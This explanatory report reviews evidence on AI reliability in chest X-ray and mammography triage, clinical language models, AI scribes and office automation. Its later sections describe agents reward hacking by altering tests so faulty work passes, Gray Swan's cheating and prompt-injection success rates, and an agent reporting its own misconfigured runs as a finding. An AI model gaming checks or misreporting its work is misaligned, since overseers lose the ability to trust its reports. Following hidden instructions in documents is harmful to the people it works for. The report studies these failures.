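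Both Danish studies used old X-rays. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system for a year on new X-rays at five British hospital sites. The system ran in shadow deployment, meaning its output had no effect on patients' care. It classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses.

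The researchers give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 misses divided by all the X-rays. But the system would have acted alone only on the X-rays it called normal, and it was seriously wrong on 0.25% of those, or about one in 400. The true figure may be higher, because the experts reviewed only disagreements, so they would not have found a tumour that both the system and the radiologist had missed. Such a tumour would also have gone unreported without the AI.

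When AI clears a scan, the chance that it is wrong depends as much on the patients as on the software. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews 11 studies and includes counts that can be compared.

| X-rays | Share cleared | Sensitivity | Wrong clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,309,443 at visa centres in the United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
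| 1,012,851 in India | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,670 at Dutch hospitals | 53.0% | 92.0% | 1 in 49 |
| 20,944 at a Singapore hospital | 28.6% | 97.6% | 1 in 20 |
| 1,529 at Danish hospitals (ChestLink) | 8.5% | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one clearance in 1,000 was wrong, because only three X-rays in 1,000 were abnormal. ChestLink was far better at finding disease, but 72% of the Danish X-rays were abnormal. The studies also defined "abnormal" differently, and many of the wrong clearances would not have changed treatment.

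The review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use. That seems premature, since only two of the 11 studies tested AI on new X-rays as they came in. In the larger study, with 575,549 X-rays from Russia, the software reportedly caught 99.9% of abnormal X-rays with no false alarms. Other systems with a sensitivity above 99% raised false alarms on between 2% and 72% of normal X-rays. The review's lead author also led the Russian study, so it would help if an independent group repeated it.

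### The proposal to let AI read first

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospitals, told a panel of hospital executives that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulations allowed it. He wants AI to read mammograms and X-rays first and radiologists to look only at those it marks as abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. AI would then be the default reader for every negative result. Katz expects this to save money and let hospitals screen more women.

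On the same panel, David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center network, said his hospitals' AI reads mammograms better than people do. He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But breast cancer is so rare that declaring every woman in MASAI's standard group cancer-free would have been wrong only about 67 times in 10,000.

The figure also depends on which cancers one counts. In the Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores included 107 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or 1.5 per 10,000. They also included 625 interval cancers, which bring the total to about 10 per 10,000. By the same broader count, pairs of Swedish radiologists were wrong about 18 times for every 10,000 women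 they cleared in MASAI's standard group. Lubarsky's figure doesn't include a follow-up period, so it can't show whether AI is better than radiologists.

Other evidence supports Katz better. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the relevant comparison is between AI and one reader. In the English study with 39 months of follow-up, Google's AI found more cancers than the first reader. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% compared with 95.2%), but within the margin the researchers had set. The Norwegian data also support Katz. If nobody had read the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, the 107 cancers that radiologists found there would have been missed. But the 3% that the AI scored highest included 344 interval cancers that radiologists had missed, and they might have found some of these with more time for those examinations. Old images can't show how many, since a high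 score doesn't guarantee that a radiologist will see the tumour or recall the woman.

Katz's plan is most like the AI method in the Spanish trial, which found more cancers than standard reading but also recalled more women. In that trial, however, two radiologists read each examination the AI did not clear. A New York hospital that used only one radiologist might find fewer cancers.

The benefit also depends on the type of scan. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the gain came from ordinary digital mammograms, where AI raised detection by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image and is now common in the United States, neither figure changed much, although the workload still fell by 65.5%. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage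 Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a Norwegian simulation with 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. It suggests that AI could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Katz's plan might therefore save American radiologists a lot of time without finding more cancer.

### What radiologists reply

Most of the radiologists who responded publicly rejected the plan. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Some women would certainly be harmed because AI missed their cancers, as some already are when radiologists miss them. The studies above don't suggest that AI would miss many more cancers on mammograms, though none has tested AI-only reading on women who depended on it.

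Other critics dispute the savings. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, pointed out that radiologists account for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing all of them would not close its expected $1.2 billion deficit. This is a fair objection to the promise of "major savings", although even half a percent of that budget is $46 million a year. It doesn't address Katz's argument that AI would let hospitals screen more women, because that depends on how many examinations radiologists have time to read.

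Brunner also cites hallucinations, statements in an AI's output that nothing in the image supports. They are a problem for generative models that write whole reports. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the Stanford radiologist Amy Hong estimates that they occur in 15% to 20% of such reports, and the rate ranged from 5% to 55% among four models she compared. But the mammography systems in the trials produce scores and marks, not written reports. They can give a healthy woman a high score or miss a tumour, and the trial results already include those errors.

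Seth raises a stronger objection in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, arguing that besides spotting abnormalities, radiologists interpret a scan in light of the patient's history, symptoms and earlier images, which current AI can't do. Seth is a radiologist at Rad AI, which makes AI tools for radiologists, and so has an interest in both the technology and its customers. For chest X-rays, the second Danish study supports the argument, since the AI's misses were more severe than the radiologists'. The argument seems weaker for breast screening, where most women have no symptoms and the reader mainly has to decide whether to recall them.

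Some of the replies are about trust and responsibility. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compares AI to an autopilot and says he would still choose a plane with two pilots, whatever the data showed. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents Katz's own doctors, wants AI to strengthen physicians' judgement, not replace it. In these replies, neither Succi nor the union says how accurate AI would have to be before a hospital could rely on it.

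Radiologists disagree about whether AI can interpret chest X-rays autonomously. In an informal RSNA poll, 31.6% of respondents sided with Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks it can.

### Which trial would decide it?

Existing accuracy figures may not hold in New York. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of AI reading mammograms on its own and finds an average AUC of 0.89. The AUC is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen woman with cancer higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The review estimates that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Even a good system may need adjusting. When researchers ran Google's system on new mammograms at 12 English sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold.

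A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites will test whether AI can replace the second person who reads each mammogram (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). There is already some evidence that it can. In a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250 (AuntMinnie). But a person still reads every mammogram with this setup, so even a good result would not show that AI can clear women without a human reader.

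Testing Katz's plan would require a trial that randomly assigns American women to the usual reading by one radiologist or to AI that clears low-scoring examinations without a radiologist. Researchers would have to follow both groups for at least two years and compare their rates of interval cancer and recall, and how advanced the interval cancers were. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and an American trial with the same margin would probably need a similar number. At the Swedish rate, a 20% increase would mean about 3.5 more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Before starting, the researchers would have to decide whether saving radiologists' time would justify an increase of that size, or whether to use a smaller margin, which would require a larger trial.

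## How reliable are language models at diagnosis, treatment and medical notes?

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now match or beat doctors at naming the likely diagnosis from a written record. Their treatment advice is less reliable, mostly because it leaves out things the patient needs. In Kenya, clinicians wrote better notes when a language model checked their work, but a trial did not show that their patients did better.

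Most of the evidence comes from outside real patient care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in Nature Medicine, points out that most comparisons of doctors and AI use simulated or neatly structured cases, which cannot establish that a system is safe in real care. The tested models also tend to be old by the time the results are published.

### Written cases

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic software on the difficult teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases and put it first in 52%. The model may have seen some of the cases in training, but it did not do significantly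 worse on cases published after its training data ended (74%) than on earlier ones (80%).

On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview's median score was 89%, while doctors without AI had scored 34% in an earlier study. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%.

Brodeur and colleagues write that the model outperformed doctors in all their experiments, which goes slightly beyond their data. One experiment used only six unpublished cases, so the difference it found could be due to chance. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed, and those may matter most when a system acts without a check. The title of the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, made a bolder claim, which the journal version dropped.

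### How NOHARM grades harm

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee safe advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, revised 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how much harm could follow if someone followed a model's advice exactly as written. The benchmark uses 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, ten in each of ten specialties, with details altered to protect the patients. Each question also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 items.

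The grading works as follows.

1. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. The researchers merged these into 4,249 actions.
2. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly necessary).
3. The rating determines both the type of error and its severity, as the table shows. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. Otherwise it drops to moderate.
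4. Another language model compares the advice with the list of actions. Its judgements agreed with doctors' about as closely as doctors agreed with each other.

| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Leaving the action out (omission) | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Nothing, because the benefit is uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Recommending the action (commission) | Mild, moderate or severe |

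The overall score combines precision (the share of recommended actions that were appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model cannot score well by recommending very few actions or by recommending everything. Mild, moderate and severe harms carry weights of 1, 8 and 24.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The researchers present Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

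Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than even the worst system's.

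Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An omission may do no harm if a doctor reads the advice and would have thought of the missing step anyway, but nobody adds that step if the advice takes effect by default. Omissions are also hard to notice because, as Wu and colleagues note, an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

The percentages don't estimate how often patients would be harmed, because the researchers chose cases for their clinical importance and the automatic grader often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model might reasonably have left to the doctor. But every system did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed, so they may be less reliable on real records, which are full of such details.

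Answers improved by an average of 2.6 percentage points more when a model from another company revised them than when the original model reviewed its own work. This suggests that models from different companies make at least partly different errors. But the gain depended on having a strong model do the final review, and some combinations did worse than the best single model.

### Doctors with an AI assistant

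Wu and colleagues also tested whether doctors could use such advice. In April 2026 they recruited 101 American generalists, each of whom wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases the doctors could use only ordinary references and internet searches, for two they had GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order and graded the plans the same way as the models' answers.

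Doctors scored higher with access to AI than without it, but lower than many of the leading models working alone. Some never opened the chat. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case with GPT-5.4 and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's answers to their messages.

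That last result shows that doctors and AI noticed different things, but it may exaggerate the benefit of combining them. The benchmark rewards completeness and doesn't account for cost, so a long list of extra tests can raise the score even though the tests would take money and patients' time. The doctors were also writing plans for patients they would never meet, and some may have written less than they would have in practice.

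### Real emergency records

In a separate experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly chosen emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave the unedited text to o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and to two experienced physicians. Each listed likely diagnoses at three points in the visit, using only the information recorded by then. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from the AI. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

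| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest when the least information was available. At triage, the model was right for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients. The scores are rather uncertain, because the two scoring physicians gave the same score only 54% of the time.

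The experiment tested second opinions, and Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that giving a second opinion is different from making decisions in real time or managing patients. An emergency doctor must decide who needs treatment at once and who can go home, often before anyone knows the diagnosis. The physicians in the experiment also couldn't see or hear the patient, which probably hurt their performance more than the model's.

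In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, a system that runs an emergency visit from start to finish in a simulated electronic record. It questions the patient, orders tests, reads the results, prescribes drugs, books operations and arranges admission. A second language model plays the patient and answers from a real patient's documented history. MIRA's planning tool uses o1-preview, a model that is more than two years old.

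MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases. Given the same cases in the same simulation, four board-certified physicians were right 78.1% of the time, and a group of six that included four junior doctors was right 71.1% of the time. In a larger set of 574 cases, MIRA's accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

The cases were easier in one important way than those doctors usually see in an emergency department. All the patients had one of eight conditions, and the researchers kept only those whose emergency diagnosis matched the final one, so that the record would contain the evidence needed for a diagnosis. The benchmark therefore includes only patients whose original doctors got the diagnosis right, and it leaves out many whose illness misleads doctors at first. The physicians in the study also had to use an unfamiliar interface, which may explain some of their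 errors.

In Ferber and colleagues' study, a physician also reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or unsafe opioid doses. With so few patients, the true rate of any one of these problems could still be as high as about 5%. Of 468 prescriptions, 11 had the wrong numerical dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

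In a further test with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and nine who could have gone home. Erring toward admission is sensible, although the extra admissions would matter in a hospital short of beds. Ferber and colleagues expect hospitals to begin with narrower tasks, such as drafting orders or checking medication lists, and to have physicians review the results.

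### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training, rather than doctors. The tool, AI Consult, reads the record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

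*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the tool's introduction in early 2025, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to it. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without. A panel of 108 physicians read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each record came from.

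The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The panel's physicians judged strictly, or at least inconsistently, because two who read the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

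At first the tool made little difference to what clinicians did. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

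Two deaths show how AI Consult might help and how it can fail. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to the tool. It was running in shadow deployment and had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination, but the clinician couldn't see them. An infant with low oxygen died in the group whose clinicians did have access. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but this was early in the rollout and the clinician may never have seen the alert.

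Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. Among patients reached by phone, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. Fewer than 40% of patients responded, so the comparison is weak.

### The Kenyan trial of patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues aimed to measure AI Consult's effect on patients directly. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The tool used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o.

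The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
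| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two results probably point in different directions because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If failures were more common at the clinics where more patients saw a clinician with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Neither result is clear evidence of benefit or harm.

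Clinicians with the tool wrote better records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 records, and those from clinicians with the tool had about 70% greater odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the researchers found little sign of better care in the areas where they checked specific decisions. Clinicians with and without the tool prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about equally often, and the tool didn't detectably change how they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

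### Why didn't better records lead to better outcomes?

The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and few medical interventions halve the failure rate of ordinary primary care. Under the same assumptions about how similar each clinician's patients are, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a true 23% reduction in failures. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

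Most mistakes in primary care also don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks. The earlier study's raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many of the patients had infections that would probably have cleared up whatever the clinician did. An unnecessary antibiotic or a missed case of high blood pressure can do harm, but the harm usually doesn't show up within 14 days.

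Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of care. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have gone elsewhere to get a drug they didn't need. If so, a tool that discourages unnecessary prescriptions could lead more patients to come back unsatisfied.

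Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care. The raters in both studies judged what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. In the trial, clinicians could also copy its suggestions into the record. A clinician who examined a patient properly but wrote two lines would have received a poor rating without the tool and a better one with it, even though the patient's treatment was the same. Fuller records probably account for some of the gap, but not all of it, since the earlier study also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

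Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28% of cases. Better compliance might have produced a larger effect, but some of the advice was wrong, and the trial did not test what would happen if the advice took effect automatically.

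Penda's clinics already had regular audits and electronic records, so there may have been less room for improvement than elsewhere. A newer model might also do better than GPT-4o, but it would still depend on clinicians to enter the right information and act on the alerts. The tool costs about four cents per patient, and clinicians who had it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, so a clinic might reasonably use it while waiting for larger trials.

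### Notes written by AI

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the note for the doctor to check and sign. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. The doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and judged 44% of these inventions major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes left out 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences, and 17% of these omissions were major.

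On average, there was about one major invention for every five notes and about two major omissions for every three. These averages include results from some instructions to the model that worked badly. The researchers report that with better instructions, major errors fell below the rates other studies had found in notes written by people. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe, and comparing rates from different studies is risky because their methods of counting errors differ.

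Notes written by people also contain mistakes. Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 22,889 American patients who had read their own notes. About 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the scribe study, because patients may have read several notes and don't notice the same things as doctors. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small Japanese trial in which notes drafted with AI and checked by a clinician were better than notes written by clinicians alone.

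Medication lists are easier to score, because each drug is either on the list or not. MIRA recorded 95.2% of the drugs that patients were already taking at home, and 99.6% of those it recorded were correct, so most of its errors were omissions. The patients were simulated and answered consistently, but real patients may forget a drug or know it only by its appearance.

In both the scribe study and the MIRA test, omissions were more common than inventions. They are also harder for a doctor to catch. A doctor can see an invented symptom on the page and question it, but can notice a missing one only by remembering that the patient mentioned it or going back to the recording.

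## How reliable is automation in routine office work?

In blind comparisons of finished documents, experts now usually rate the best AI's work at least as highly as a professional's. But AI agents still fail most projects in a test built from real freelance commissions, and at one research group no model met the group's standard for employees on any of the staff tasks tested. On narrower tasks, such as copying facts out of documents, AI and people often have similar error rates. The harm from these errors depends on whether someone catches them early and on what the people affected must do to get them corrected. Errors in Michigan, Australia and Britain involving software far simpler than today's AI showed how much the correction process matters.

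### Tests on paid work

OpenAI built its office-work test, GDPval, from tasks that experienced professionals do in their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation choose the better of two versions, one by a professional and one by a model, without knowing which is which. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

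When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a figure of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer assignments. Its GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on that test than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

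A model can score high on GDPval with work that still needs correcting, because graders only choose the better of two documents. A clumsy memo and a dangerous one also count as equal losses. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses for OpenAI judged about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Axios reports that models finished the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than the professionals, but that comparison excludes the time people spend checking the output.

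The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, from floor plans and animated advertisements to data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a rapid rise, though Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other newly tested models. Much of the index is design, video and 3D modelling, so it is a poor guide to how well AI processes forms.

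The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, much as an office might have one AI approve another's work. The researchers tuned the AI judge until it agreed with people about the overall pass rate of older models. It then passed 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5, a model it hadn't seen before, whereas people passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a checker can go wrong. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered a crude, untextured 3D model alongside it. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

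Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had a Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results by hand against the criteria they use for one another's work.

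The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch published results for two newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but neither met the full standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Work that meets most of the criteria can still be useless. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion would have learned something false. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the October results if an employee had submitted them.

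Epoch's scores slightly understate what AI can do in office work, because the researchers dropped each task once a model had mastered it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. Automation will probably spread through many offices in the same way, one small task at a time.

The three tests differ mainly in their criteria for success. Epoch's criterion is the most relevant to AI by default, since nobody is there to fix the remaining 18%. But Epoch's work is unusually open-ended, and models did best on its well-defined parts, such as coding and data analysis. A payroll department has far more well-defined work than a research group does.

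### Agents that cheat

An agent can also appear to have completed a task when it hasn't. If developers reward a model in training for passing a check, it may learn to pass the check without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the share of runs in which agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

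| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan chose situations where cheating was possible, and many office tasks give a model no chance to cheat, so the figures don't mean that Grok would falsify half of a company's invoices.

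Gray Swan argues that even low rates of cheating matter, since agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time has a chance of over 98%. Cheating is also harder to catch than an ordinary mistake, because the agent has produced exactly the result the check is designed to accept.

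Outsiders can also make an otherwise reliable agent misbehave. An agent that handles post or invoices reads text written by strangers, some of whom may hide instructions in it. Gray Swan made up to 15 such attacks on each model. The attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, iAfrica reports. A human clerk might accept a forged invoice but would be unlikely to follow instructions hidden in it in white text.

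### Copying, transcribing and answering customers

Researchers can compare AI and people more directly on narrow tasks with right answers. Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2025) did so during six systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the results of every study on a question. For 63 studies, one team extracted the facts by hand, and another had Anthropic's Claude extract them and then checked its work. The team using Claude got 91.0% of the items right, compared with 89.0% for the team working by hand, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Both error rates are far above those for plain typing. The study compared people with and without AI, so it doesn't show how accurate Claude would have been unchecked.

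In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their speech recognition software did as well as professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of the words wrong in a standard set of telephone conversations. Software and people can make different kinds of errors even when their error rates match. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the audio clips they tested. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, such as added violence or a false statement about someone's health. Newer systems may invent less. Typists mishear words far more often than they make up sentences, so a reviewer used to human transcripts may not be looking for invented ones.

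One of the best comparisons in customer service is a hiring study by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025). A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the decision in both cases. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. Asking everyone the same questions is a repetitive task that suits automation. However, the AI only gathered information, so a recruiter could still catch a poor interview.

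AI does less well when it has to take actions across several office programs. On a test based on business workflows from the automation company Zapier, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 69%, in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models. That score is hard to judge without knowing how office staff would do on the same workflows.

A model's overall score can also mislead buyers about how well it does a particular kind of work. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis tested 28 models on simulated company operations. GPT-5.5 came third overall and first in customer service, but 20th in tasks that used Teams. Mistral Medium 3.5 came 18th overall and fourth at email, but near the bottom in personnel work. A company that wants to automate its personnel department needs to test models on personnel tasks.

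Consistency also matters, because an automated process repeats the same task thousands of times. IBTimes UK reports that on questions that require finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. More likely, the model always gets some questions right and repeatedly fails on others. That would be better for an employer than random errors, which could occur on any kind of question, because the employer could identify the difficult kinds and give them to a person.

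### How small errors add up

An agent that pays an invoice has to open the email, find the amount, match it to an order and confirm the supplier's bank details, among other steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any error spoils the result, the chance of a correct result after n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
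| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails at about four in ten 50-step jobs. To complete 95% of these jobs correctly, it could make only about one error per 1,000 steps.

Checks along the way change this a great deal. If a reviewer checks every step and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and 90% of the jobs succeed. But reviewers also make mistakes. If this one also changes 1% of the correct steps to wrong ones, only 55% of the jobs succeed, which is worse than having no reviewer. Correct steps outnumber errors by 99 to one here, so wrongly changing even a small share of them adds many errors.

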